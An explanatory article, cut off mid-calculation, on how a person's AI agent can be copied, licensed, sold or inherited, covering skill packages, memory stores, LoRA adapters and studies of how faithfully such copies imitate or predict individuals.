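# Copying, licensing and selling a person's AI agent: consent, rights and safety

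## What a personal agent consists of and which parts can be copied

A personal AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that has learned from one person's records and does some of that person's work, such as answering messages, reviewing documents, making appointments and writing in something like the person's own style. After a year or two of use, it can hold much of what the person knows and how they work, and other people may come to want it. For example, a company might want the expertise without hiring the expert, or a family might want the agent after the person dies. The source person is the human whose traces, knowledge or manner went into the agent. The recipient is whoever buys, licenses, inherits or otherwise receives it.

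A personal agent consists of several parts that run together, and the source person can hand over only some of them like files. A few are plain text and can be copied in seconds. Others work only with one particular model or are stored on a company's servers. Some, such as the password to a mailbox, should not be handed over at all.

### Serving a person and standing in for one

Researchers use the phrase "personal agent" for two different kinds of software. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), a paper on how agents search their memories, it means an assistant that keeps track of its user's preferences, habits and goals and acts on that user's behalf. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) reserve the phrase for software that replicates a person's voice, reasoning and identity in conversation, and call the assistant "personalized". It is less confusing to call the assistant a *personalised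 agent* and the replica a *stand-in agent*. LuFlot is a public stand-in agent, which Fenwick and Jurcys (2025) describe in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* as a text-based tool, built on the writings of the philosopher Luciano Floridi, that his students and followers can question.

A personalised agent holds facts about its user, such as a food allergy or a preference for morning flights, that are of little use to a stranger. A stand-in is worth copying because it holds what the person would say or decide for somebody else. In practice, a personalised agent can become a stand-in with little extra material. Wellyanto and colleagues built a stand-in for one of their paper's authors without training a model, using ten years of his messages, a personality questionnaire and a self-description. An assistant with access to its user's mailbox already has the message archive, the only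 one of those ingredients that takes years to accumulate.

### The parts and who controls them

*Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) divides an agent into five components that can change independently: the core model, tools, memory of the user, learned skills, and safety or policy constraints. A slightly different list is more useful for someone who wants to pass an agent on, because it separates the person's knowledge from the person's manner.

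| Part | What it is | Who normally controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The general language model that the agent runs on before anyone adds anything personal | The model provider; anyone, if the weights are free to download |
| Instructions | Standing orders: priorities, limits, how to use tools | The source person, often starting from a vendor's template |
| Persona | Tone, habits, ways of dealing with others | The source person |
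| Knowledge module | Know-how: procedures, standards, rules of judgement | The source person, though an employer may have a claim |
| Memory store | Saved records of past conversations and work, which the agent searches while answering | The source person, or the provider that hosts it |
| Adapter | A small set of extra trained weights that changes how the base model behaves | Whoever trained it and stores it |
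| Voice or face model | A model that generates speech or video in the person's likeness | Often the company that hosts it |
| Account permissions | Passwords, keys and approvals for acting in mail, code or payment systems | The source person and the services that granted them |

Control here means the practical ability to open something or switch it off. Legal ownership is a separate and less settled matter.

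### What copies easily

Most of the personal material is text. OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own machines, keeps such text in a folder described in its manual page *Agent workspace*. The folder has separate files for operating instructions, persona and tone, and the user's preferences and relationships, along with a daily log, a file of long-term memories and a subfolder of skills. To move the agent, its owner copies the folder to a new computer and tells the program where to find it. The new computer could technically belong to someone else.

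A knowledge module usually travels as a skill package, a folder of readable instructions and reference files that an agent loads when a task needs it. According to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), a package typically contains a name and description by which the agent finds the skill, instructions, templates and examples, and sometimes scripts that the agent can run. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills for OpenClaw and similar agents, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Packages drawn from one person seem far rarer. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that makes such packages from chat logs, work documents and email, and reports that its public gallery held 215 skills in May 2026.

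That software writes a person's working rules to one file and their manner to another, and a recipient can load either alone. Zhou and colleagues separate them because, in their view, many failures of persona systems come from mixing up factual knowledge, judgement and tone. They don't claim that the package reproduces a person. The split still has an obvious commercial use, since a firm can copy an engineer's review checklist without copying her manner.

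Memory is also mostly text, but it is harder to copy exactly. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) distinguishes the chat history (the raw transcripts) from the memory (the profile the chatbot has built of its user). Most of the large chatbots let users download the transcripts, but users tend to have to transfer the profile by a cruder method. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* tells new users to paste a ready-made prompt into their old chatbot, which then writes out what it has stored about them, and to paste the answer into Claude. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes much the same procedure, which Google did not offer in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom as of spring 2026. The new chatbot receives a summary written by the old one, which nobody has checked against the original stored memory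 unless the user did.

Moving between agents whose files are open is more orderly, but it still rearranges the memories. Nous Research's *Migrate from OpenClaw* explains how the company's agent, Hermes, imports an OpenClaw folder. Hermes copies the persona file unchanged, which preserves the agent's manner. It splits the long-term memory into entries, merges them with any existing ones and removes duplicates. It also combines all the daily logs into a single file.

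Letta, which makes software for building agents, designed its *Agent File (.af)* format to store a whole agent in one file. The file contains the system prompt, the blocks of memory about personality and user, the complete message history and the source code of the tools. According to Letta's own documentation, it leaves out archival memory, which Letta plans to add later, and it names the base model but doesn't include it. The export also rightly blanks every password and key. Letta therefore overstates what the file can do when it describes the contents as everything required to re-create "the exact same agent".

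The parts are separate on disk, but their contents overlap, and no file format prevents this. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that has stored a user's medical restriction. The fact may begin as one line in the memory store and can later turn up in a summary, a revised instruction and a skill for booking appointments. Deleting the original line leaves the others in place. So a source person who hands over "only the skills" may also be handing over some of the memory, and would have to read the files to find out.

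### What depends on someone else's model

An adapter is harder to pass on, and the reason lies in the arithmetic. A language model is largely made of big tables of numbers, called weight matrices. The usual method of personalising one, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each matrix *W* as it is and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

*A* and *B* are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as *W*. The rank *r* sets how thin they are, and α sets how strongly the correction counts. If *W* has 2,048 rows and columns, it has about 4.2 million entries. At rank 16, *A* and *B* together have 65,536, a sixty-fourth as many. Training changes only *A* and *B*, so only they need to be stored for each person. *Small Is Enough* (2026) uses this method to capture a user's writing style. Its adapter trains on pairs of texts, a machine-style version and the user's own, and the training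 score counts only the words the user wrote.

The result is a small file. In *Heirloom* (2026), a paper about personalised models on phones, one person's adapter has 17.4 million parameters and takes up 35 megabytes, on a base model of 1.7 billion parameters. Anyone could email it in two or three pieces. However, the adapter is useless without its base model, because it consists entirely of corrections to that model's weights. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which each user's adapter starts from a common model already tuned for the task. If that model changes, the corrections no longer apply. In one of the upgrades that *Heirloom* examines, the old adapter cannot be attached because the new base model has fewer layers, uses a different internal design in three out of four of them, and numbers word fragments differently.

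*Heirloom* also shows that an adapter need not be purely personal. The phone vendor first trains the adapter on public examples, and the phone then trains it further on the user's history. The resulting adapter is partly the vendor's work, and no one can separate the vendor's part of the file from the user's.

If the base model is free to download, a recipient can get the right version and keep it for good. If it is closed, the provider, rather than the buyer or seller of the agent, decides how long the adapted version stays available. OpenAI is now closing the service through which its customers trained such versions. According to a company notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and the models they have trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the base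 model they are built on.

Model providers are also gaining control over the record of an agent's work. Engineers at Earendil, a company that makes agent tools, complain in *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026) that providers now return part of each session in a form that no other model can use: encrypted reasoning, compressed context that only the provider can decrypt, and identifiers for files that exist only on the provider's servers. Earendil has a commercial interest in portable sessions, but readers can check each item on its list. OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Notion signed Interoperable Context (2026), an open letter that supports letting customers move skills, instructions and documents between agents but accepts that conversation histories, memories and personalisation may reasonably stay private within one platform. Under that approach, customers could move the knowledge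 module but perhaps not much of what makes the agent personal. A W3C community group on agent memory adopted a charter in June 2026 to develop a common memory format, with ways to revoke sharing and erase shared data, but people have yet to adopt the format.

A voice or face model is a set of weights, and whoever holds the weights can copy them, but customers of a hosted cloning service often don't hold them. The voice or face model is also the part of an agent that strangers most readily take for the person, and the part that lawmakers call a *digital replica*.

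Copying an agent deliberately leaves out its account permissions. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) describes a package format that Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel developed together. The package contains skills and the settings for connecting to outside tools, while the program that loads it handles permissions, approvals and decisions about whom to trust. In the paper's example, a copy of a software-release assistant includes full instructions for rolling back a bad release but no permission to do so.

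### Mira's agent, and five ways of passing it on

Mira, an invented engineer, spent ten years at two employers and now works for herself. Her agent's knowledge module holds her rules for reviewing code, which are to check first who can log in, then what outsiders can type into the system, and last whether the code is tidy. Its memory store holds ten years of messages with colleagues, clients and friends. She also has an adapter trained on her writing, which runs on a freely downloadable base model, and a cloned voice hosted by a speech company.

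Three firms ask Mira for a copy of her agent. A bank wants the review rules for its own coding agents. A consultancy wants the agent to join calls with its clients and answer as Mira. A software company that competes with one of her old employers wants everything, including the messages.

*Copying*, in the strict sense, means only making a second set of the agent's files or weights while Mira keeps hers. It doesn't determine what anyone is allowed to do with them. *Giving access* doesn't require a copy. Mira can run the agent herself and let the consultancy send it questions, which is called hosted access. With a handed-over copy, the recipient gets the files. Hosted access may be all the consultancy needs, even if it asked for a "copy".

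*Licensing* means giving permission for a set purpose, period and price, while Mira keeps whatever rights she had. It would suit the bank. A licence can come with hosted access or with a copy of the agent. The difference matters to Mira because she can switch off a service she runs, but she has no access to the bank's computers.

The software company has *selling outright* in mind. Mira would give up her rights, possibly including the right to offer the same rules to anyone else. She would also have to delete her own copies of the files, since a sale doesn't remove them from her disk. She can sell only what she owns, which excludes the base model and may exclude the voice model, depending on the speech company's terms. The messages are also full of the words of third parties, the other people who appear in a source person's records. Wellyanto and colleagues counted 2,949 third parties in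 the ten-year archive behind their stand-in. Fenwick and Jurcys argue that the person should hold the ultimate rights over a digital twin's use, transfer and deletion, even when a company built it. They are proposing what the law should be, and Jurcys is a co-founder of a personal data company.

*Inheriting* differs from the other four because Mira has died and can no longer set terms or object. Methuku and Myakala (2025), in *Digital Doppelgangers*, distinguish a clone made during someone's lifetime from a "generative ghost", which others build from a dead person's traces. Mira's agent is a clone made during her lifetime and could keep running after her death. Methuku and Myakala find no clear guidance in inheritance law on whether such a clone passes to the heirs, and they warn that a provider's terms of service may override the person's wishes. Mira's family might therefore still have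 the review rules and messages on her laptop but lose her voice along with her account.

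## How a person's records become a transferable package

Mira's review rules are scattered through ten years of code review comments, decisions in chat threads and notes on things that went wrong. Before the bank can license the rules, Mira or a program has to turn those records into something an agent can load. A program can write the rules out as a skill package, keep the records themselves in a searchable memory store, or train an adapter on them. The choice largely determines how much a recipient can read and correct, and whether the result still works when the base model changes.

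### From chat logs to a folder of files

COLLEAGUE.SKILL, which Zhou and colleagues built at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, writes the rules out as text. It was originally meant to keep the standards and judgement of a departing teammate. The user names the person, can add a few details, and supplies material. The program accepts messages from Slack and from the Chinese office platforms Feishu and DingTalk, WeChat exports, email archives, PDFs, screenshots and pasted text.

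How much the program can collect by itself depends on the platform. According to the project page of Zhou and colleagues, a user of Lark, the international version of Feishu, only has to enter a name, as long as the program's bot is in the relevant group chats. Slack requires an administrator to install a bot and limits free accounts to 90 days of messages. The page also ranks the material by usefulness. For a colleague, the person's own long writing, such as design documents and review comments, comes first, then replies in which they decided something, and then casual group chat. This order makes sense because a review comment often contains both a rule and the reason for it.

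The program stores the material in local folders and runs two sets of prompts over it. One set, the capability track, searches for working methods, technical standards, review criteria and lessons from past mistakes. The other, the behaviour track, searches for tone, habits of expression and ways of dealing with people. From Mira's comments, the capability track might extract the rule that a reviewer checks the login first, and the behaviour track might record that she phrases most of her objections as questions.

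Zhou and colleagues define the resulting package as

S = (A, M, L)

*A* is the set of generated files. *M* is the machine-readable information that other programs need to identify and install the package. *L* is the package's history, which consists of the version number, the time of the last update, the number of corrections and the record of earlier versions. On disk, the package has seven main files.

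| File | What it holds |
|---|---|
| work.md | The know-how, as a document that people can edit |
| persona.md | The manner, also editable, with a log of corrections |
| work_skill.md | The know-how alone, in a form that an agent can load |
| persona_skill.md | The manner alone, in a form that an agent can load |
| SKILL.md | Both together, with rules for combining them |
| manifest.json | Information for installers, such as compatible agents and commands |
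| meta.json | Origin, version and number of corrections |

The program generates the loadable files from the two editable ones. To change a rule, Mira should edit work.md, because the next update will overwrite anything she has typed into SKILL.md.

This definition describes a set of files. It doesn't guarantee that an agent that loads them behaves like Mira, or that the files rest on much evidence. Every input field is optional, and the project page's demonstration of a colleague starts from a single line giving a job grade at the technology company ByteDance, a personality type and the label "blame-shifter". The resulting agent dodges responsibility for a bug. Such an agent reproduces a stereotype supplied by its user, yet its files look just like those of a package built from ten years of records.

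Public Agent Wiki's *distilly skill*, a copy of the program's later, stricter instructions from September 2026, requires an exact quotation from the source material for each new claim about a person. The program also will not create a profile without source text. A reader can trace a claim to its origin, but the claim may still be a bad inference from a real quotation.

### Corrections and earlier versions

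Zhou and colleagues expect the first version to contain mistakes, and they let users correct it in ordinary language. If the correction concerns know-how, the program writes a patch for work.md. If the patch's heading matches an existing section, the patch replaces that section, so it must repeat anything from the old section that should be kept. Otherwise, the program adds the patch as a new section.

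Corrections of manner take a different form, {scene, wrong, correct}. Suppose that the agent, answering as Mira, rejects a trainee's code with one curt line, and Mira objects. The record might read:

- **scene:** a trainee submits a page with no login check
- **wrong:** "Rejected. No login check."
- **correct:** "Who should be able to open this page?"

The scene matters because Mira may be willing to be curt with a senior engineer, and a general instruction to be gentler would have changed both cases.

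Before applying a correction, the program archives the current version. It then raises the version number and regenerates the loadable files. The user can roll back to any archived version. But if Mira deletes a client's name from work.md, the name stays in the earlier versions until she clears those as well.

Someone other than the source person can make the corrections. The paper's examples are in the third person ("he would not say that"), as a manager or former teammate might phrase them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can carry the editor's bias and make disputed evidence look settled. In the September version, a correction made in conversation is held until the user reviews it. This protects against the agent's mistakes, but the user may be biased against the colleague.

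### Colleagues, public figures and relationships

The program comes with three presets, which share a pipeline but differ in their prompts, sources and assumptions about consent. The colleague preset focuses on work. In the paper's example, it produces a reviewer that checks authentication, input validation, rate limits, response format and the exposure of sensitive data before less important matters.

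The public-figure preset, which the software calls "celebrity", adds a research stage covering a person's works, interviews, decisions, style of expression, reception by others and timeline. It includes tools for downloading subtitles and transcribing audio. A quality check then looks for source links, stated limitations and tensions within the person's views, among other things. The check can flag thin evidence but can't establish that the evidence is true. The World of Chinese's *Humans Distilled* (2026) reports that developers published a similar package on the code-sharing site GitHub soon after the Chinese education consultant Zhang Xuefeng died in March 2026, based on his interviews and writings.

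The relationship preset covers partners, former partners, relatives and friends. It looks for emotional triggers and how two people quarrel and make up. The demonstration on the project page uses six months of chat logs with someone the user has a crush on. Zhou and colleagues warn of emotional over-attachment and of simulating people without their consent, and they recommend local storage, easy deletion and sharing only by choice. These recommendations concern conduct, but the preset still produces the same kind of files as the others, which are just as easy to email.

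The public gallery held 215 skills from 165 contributors on 28 May 2026, and the project had about 18,500 stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to find again. The project is now called Distilly, and Public Agent Wiki recorded 24,573 stars on 10 September. These figures measure how widely the project has spread, but not how many people use the packages or how good they are, and Zhou and colleagues expressly decline to read their gallery's star count as evidence of either. Some of the attention came from office workers' unease that a package could replace them.

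### The format underneath

COLLEAGUE.SKILL writes its packages in Agent Skills, an existing format that Anthropic developed and released as an open standard in December 2025. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a file called SKILL.md that contains a name of at most 64 characters, a description of at most 1,024 characters and instructions in plain text. Everything else in the folder is optional.

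An agent reads such a package in stages. At startup, it loads only the name and description, roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When a task seems to match the description, it loads the whole of SKILL.md, which the specification recommends keeping under 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files only if it needs them. An agent can therefore keep hundreds of skills available without loading them all in full. For a package drawn from a person, the main file should be no longer than about 3,500 English words, and any further detail has to go into files that the agent may never open.

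The loading rule also affects know-how and manner differently. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) compares skills with the standing memory file in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The program loads the memory file at every turn, while the model loads a skill when it judges the description relevant or the user asks for it by name. That suits a review checklist better than a persona, since tone should presumably apply to every reply. The paper also classes skills as advisory, meaning they can influence what the model does but can't block an action. If Mira's package includes a rule against approving code without a second reviewer, the agent could still break it, so any firm limit has to come from the program around the agent.

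The software developer Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, liked that the specification was short but found it heavily under-specified. The specification gives a licensor an optional field for the licence's name but no mechanism for checking it, and no fields for the source person, consent or an expiry date. An author can add these under a general heading for extra information, but other programs are free to ignore them.

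The format's simplicity has nevertheless helped it spread. Google Cloud's skill registry reads the same name, description and licence fields from SKILL.md, and the Distilly project page lists eight agent programs that can find Distilly packages on a user's machine.

### Keeping the records and searching them

A memory store leaves more of the original material in place. In the usual arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, a program cuts the records into chunks and passes each one to an embedding model. This is a separate, smaller model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the program turns it into a vector *q* in the same way and compares it with the vector *d* of every chunk:

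similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The program then pastes the best-matching chunks into the base model's prompt. The model receives the text of these chunks, not the vectors used to find them. If somebody asks Mira's agent about a failed login system, the program might retrieve her messages from the week of the failure, including her client's replies.

Copying these files to a recipient is simple, but the recipient's agent may get less from them. Goyal and Ray (2026) measured this in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* using 48 invented histories. Each history had 160 questions whose answers were random codes that no model could have known in advance. They stored every history in four forms: the full transcript, searchable chunks, notes written by a model, and a table-like store with fixed fields. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, answered the questions,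 sometimes from a store the other model had written.

| Store | Llama answering | Qwen answering |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 71% | 91% |
| Searchable chunks | 53% | 56% |
| Notes written by Llama | 38% | 34% |
| Notes written by Qwen | 48% | 47% |
| Fixed fields, own store | 85% | 99% |
| Fixed fields, other model's store | 84% | 99% |

The fixed fields survived the exchange almost perfectly, but they had an advantage because Goyal and Ray had designed them around the events in the test. With real records, designers rarely know in advance what people will ask.

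Qwen's notes appear to have been better than Llama's, whichever model read them. Qwen lost 13.3 percentage points when it inherited Llama's notes, while Llama gained 9.9 from Qwen's. Goyal and Ray conclude that the notes are closely coupled to the model that wrote them, but a difference in quality is a simpler explanation. In an earlier calibration, Qwen's notes had kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's 64.5%. Most of the damage came from what the models left out, and rewriting the notes in the new reader's style recovered nothing. A reader can't recover facts missing from the notes, though current models are far stronger than these two and would presumably write better ones.

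This matters for skill packages too, since COLLEAGUE.SKILL's files are also a model's summary of a person's records. A package made with a weak model will probably stay weak when a strong agent loads it, and the remedy is to rewrite it using the original records. Goyal and Ray tested this remedy on the notes. Rewriting inherited notes without the original history never brought the new model to 90% of the score it achieved with its own notes. With the history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about 76 cents. Llama never reached it because it hit its output limit before finishing.

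With searchable chunks, the search found the necessary evidence only about 60% of the time. A better search system would find it more often, but a recipient also has to keep using the same embedding model or recompute all the vectors. When Goyal and Ray moved to a newer version of an embedding model, rebuilding all the vectors raised accuracy by 11.9 points, while rebuilding only half raised it by 5.0. Old and new vectors were both 1,024 numbers long, so the system raised no error but found the wrong chunks more often. A full rebuild cost little more than a cent per history, which is a good reason to complete it.

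The original records, whether read whole or searched, produced better answers than the notes and allow later repairs, but passing them on exposes the most about the source person and third parties. Mira could keep the messages and give the consultancy only notes drawn from them. The consultancy would then see much less of her correspondence, but it would need her help to fix anything the notes had left out.

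### Training an adapter

Training an adapter replaces readable text with numbers. Dinh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAFT*, write LoRA's correction to a weight matrix without the scaling factor:

ΔW = B · A

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank *r* of 16, *A* is 16 × 4,096 and *B* is 4,096 × 16. Together they add 131,072 weights, or 0.78% of the original 16,777,216.

An adapter of rank *r* for a square matrix of width *d* has 2*r*/*d* as many parameters as the matrix. Doubling the rank therefore doubles the adapter's size, while its share of the matrix's size halves if the matrix is twice as wide. Rank 16 is a realistic choice, since it was the most common rank among the 28 public text adapters that Dinh and colleagues collected. A full adapter corrects many matrices, and their standard version corrects seven in each of the model's 28 layers.

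The saving comes from a bottleneck. The matrix receives a list of 4,096 numbers representing the text at that point. *A* condenses the list to 16 numbers, *B* expands them back to 4,096, and the model adds the result to the output of the unchanged matrix. *B* normally starts as all zeros, so at first the adapter has no effect. Training then adjusts both matrices to bring the model's output closer to the person's own texts. In the finished file, Mira's habit of asking questions is spread over all the numbers, along with everything else the adapter has learned, so no single line corresponds to it.

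An adapter can fail on another base model even when all the dimensions match. Training fits *A* to patterns in the numbers that one particular model produces. The file would load on the other model, but that model represents text with different numbers, so the adapter would no longer make the correction it was trained to make.

Researchers are working on converting adapters from one model to another. Dinh and colleagues did this between two closely related models, Qwen2.5 7B and a version that also handles images. They ran the same 461 passages through both and calculated a matrix *T* that translates the image-capable version's internal numbers into those of the original. They then trained the converted adapters further on each new task. Average accuracy on ten text tasks was 83.3%, against 82.2% for adapters trained from scratch. That gain of about one point is small, given that the models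 were closely related and the adapters were retrained. The tasks were things like judging the sentiment of a review, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a person's style would survive the conversion.

*Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes a way to convert adapters between model families without the training data or any retraining, and reports favourable results across Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. An adapter's dependence on its base model may therefore become less of a practical obstacle. For now, a careful buyer would still want the exact base model or a promise of retraining, which would require somebody to keep the source person's texts.

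### What a recipient can do with each

| | Skill package | Memory store | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | All of it, often in one sitting | All of it in principle, but it may run to years of messages | Only numbers |
| Correct | Edit a line | Edit or add a record and update its vector | Retrain |
| Separate | Know-how and manner have their own files | By date, project or correspondent, though one message may mix everything | No practical way |
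| Delete one item | Remove the line here and in archived versions | Remove the record, its vector and any notes drawn from it | Retrain without the item |
| Use with another base model | Yes, if the agent reads the format | Yes for text; a new embedding model needs new vectors | Only after conversion or retraining |

The skill package is the easiest to handle on every row, largely because it leaves so much out. A recipient can read the rule that logins come first but may not be able to find out which incident taught Mira that rule, or whether she made exceptions. A memory store can provide those details, but transferring it means handing over the correspondence. An adapter can capture habits of phrasing that nobody has managed to describe, but the recipient can judge it only by its output.

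"Works with another base model" is also a limited claim. Any language model can read the text, but two models may follow the same instruction differently. The bank would be wise to test Mira's checklist on some old code after each change of model.

The routes combine well. The bank needs only the work file. The consultancy wants the agent to answer as Mira, so it might take both halves of the package and an adapter for her phrasing, and leave the messages with her.

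### Moving memories and whole agents today

People who move between commercial chatbots still depend mainly on copying and pasting. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt to paste into the old chatbot, with instructions to keep the user's own words where possible and leave nothing out. Claude then extracts only what it takes to be the key information, stores it as separate entries, and may drop personal details unrelated to work. Anthropic calls the feature experimental. To move memories out of Claude, a user can ask it to write them out word for word and save the answer. The software engineer Jimenez (2026) complained in March that the import was only a prompt, with no export format or protocol behind it. That is still a fair description, though a prompt works with almost any chatbot.

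Developers' tools offer proper files, but there is no standard for what those files contain. *memorywire* (2026) points out that each of the main memory systems has its own record format and its own rules for creating and deleting records, and proposes a neutral format. Until such a format is widely adopted, moving an agent between systems means translating its memory or rewriting the code that manages it, as *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) observes. Even Letta's open Agent File, which holds a whole agent, has to be converted before another system can use it. The file names the embedding model, so a recipient knows which vectors to match or replace.

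Nous Research's *Profile Distributions* describes two ways to share an agent in the program Hermes, and much depends on which one the owner uses. In the first, the owner publishes the agent as a repository, a shared folder that keeps a history of changes. The recipient's installer takes the persona, skills, settings and scheduled tasks, and always leaves out memories and past conversations. The owner can issue improved versions later, and updates don't erase the recipient's own memories. This resembles a software subscription, and the package has a field for the licence. However, the installer doesn't remove anything from the repository, so if Mira uploads her conversations by mistake, the bank's installer will skip them but anyone with access to the repository can open them.

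The second method packs the agent into a single export file with one command. It removes passwords and keys by looking for the names of files that usually hold them. The export can still include memories, conversations and a description of the user, and nothing in the process searches the text for private information. Nous Research advises owners to list the contents before sending the file. A list of file names would show Mira that the export included her conversations, but she would have to read a skill to find a client's name in it.

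## How closely the copy matches the person

A seller who calls Mira's agent a faithful copy could mean that it sounds like her, that it decides as she would, or that it does the work as well as she does. An agent can match her in one of these ways but not the others. It might phrase its objections as Mira does and still approve code she would reject. It might also catch more faults than she does, and so do the job well without deciding as she would. Researchers test these claims by different methods, so a good score on one test is weak evidence for the other claims.

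### Sounding like the person

Wellyanto and colleagues designed the Personal Imitation Game, published in November 2026, to test whether a machine can pass for a particular person. An interrogator chats by text for up to ten minutes with two hidden players, and all three know each other. The target behaves naturally, the impersonator pretends to be the target, and the interrogator must identify the target. They discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid unrelated personal questions, such as one about last year's birthday present, so the interrogator can't use them to identify the target.

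Ten groups of three friends first played without any AI, and interrogators picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds. The researchers then added their AI stand-in for the lead author, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The other players were 20 of his friends and colleagues, who didn't know an AI was taking part. In ten rounds the AI took the author's place while a friend tried to impersonate him, and interrogators chose the AI in seven. In another 20 rounds the AI competed with the author himself, and interrogators chose the author in 13.

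Neither result is distinguishable from chance. If every interrogator had tossed a coin, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would occur about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time. The all-human result, 17 out of 30, is also consistent with guessing. If people can't reliably tell their own friends apart under these rules, an AI that goes undetected hasn't passed a very demanding test. The author also had to play two games at once whenever he faced the AI, which may have made him less like himself. A seller who advertised such a system as more convincing than a person's own friends would be claiming much more than the evidence supports.

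Players said afterwards that the AI had picked up the author's style but overdid it, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times in the same format. When one player called it incompetent, it didn't reply, whereas the real author would have pushed back. When the researchers asked at the end whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected it.

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, ran a larger test with a simpler design. They made copies of 12 people and recruited 114 of those people's acquaintances. Each acquaintance chatted for three minutes with one partner, then decided whether it was the person they knew or an AI. The best copy was a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a memory of the person's life and an adapter trained on their messages. It passed as the person in 44.4% of chats. The best copy that relied on prompting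 alone, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed in 25.0%. The real people passed in only 70.5%, which is the right baseline for judging the best copy's 44.4%.

The small model passed in 25.4% of chats when trained on 500 examples of the person's replies, and in 35.1% when trained on 4,000. Adding memory had a smaller effect, raising the pass rate from 42.1% to 44.4%. It improved ratings on personal topics but lowered them on general ones, partly because the model brought up remembered details where they didn't belong.

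How closely a copy seems to match a person depends heavily on how well the judges know that person. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, built several copies of one volunteer from ten years of private messages. They asked seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five strangers who had read a short profile, to rank the copies' replies alongside the volunteer's own. The friends ranked the real replies highest, but the strangers ranked some of the copies above them. One of the strangers' favourites combined an untrained base model with a memory store, a type of copy that the friends ranked low.

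Strangers can judge only whether a reply sounds like a plausible human being. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) treats this general human-likeness and fidelity to a particular person as separate criteria. The difference matters commercially because buyers are often strangers to the person copied. If the consultancy tried out three versions of Mira's agent without having worked with her, it might well choose the smoothest one over the one most like her. It should ask some of her old colleagues to judge, preferably people who used to write to her, since Shi and colleagues found that judges' accuracy could be predicted from how often they texted the person but not from how close they were.

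Guo and colleagues also found that adapters helped more with everyday chat, where brevity and phrasing count, while stored messages helped more with opinions and preferences. Copies that combined the two did best. This supports giving the consultancy an adapter as well as written notes, though the evidence comes from one volunteer and a small model.

All these studies used models far weaker than today's best, which would probably pass more often. The advantage of acquaintances over strangers should last longer, because it depends on what the judges know.

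### Deciding like the person

Most research on copied judgement uses survey answers, since they are easy to compare. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. Each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, then answered surveys and played economic games for real money. The researchers gave a language model each person's transcript and asked it to answer as that person would. The participants took the surveys again two weeks later.

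The second survey was necessary because people are inconsistent. Participants gave the same answer again only 79.5% of the time on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, and it would be unreasonable to expect a copy to match people better than they match themselves. The study's best-known figure is therefore a normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = share of answers the copy gets right / share of answers the person repeats

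This figure was 85% in the original version of the study. The table gives the results of the November 2026 revision, which used Claude Opus 5.5. The last column shows each result divided by 79.5%.

| Source of the predicted answers | Exact matches | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Copy from demographic facts such as age and party | 60.4% | 76% |
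| Copy from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Copy from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Normalising is fair, but it makes weak methods look good. A program that uses no information about individuals and always gives the most popular answer scores 75%. The best copy closes about two-thirds of the gap between that program and the person's own consistency, which is a real achievement but much less than "92% accurate" suggests.

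The personal material didn't help the copies predict people's choices in the money games, which come closer to actual decisions. Participants had to choose, for example, how much of a sum to share with another player. On a scale from 0 to 1, the copies with interviews and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and people's repeat choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The copies' choices were closer than the participants' to the ones that would earn the most money, even when the copies had a two-hour account of the person's life.

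Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results. They built copies from people's answers to more than 500 questions on personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and other matters. They then invited the same people to 19 new studies, which they had preregistered, meaning that they had put the plans and outcomes on record beforehand. The 164 outcomes included attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. The average correlation between the people's answers and their copies' answers was 0.197. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line prediction from the other can account for:

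0.197² ≈ 0.039

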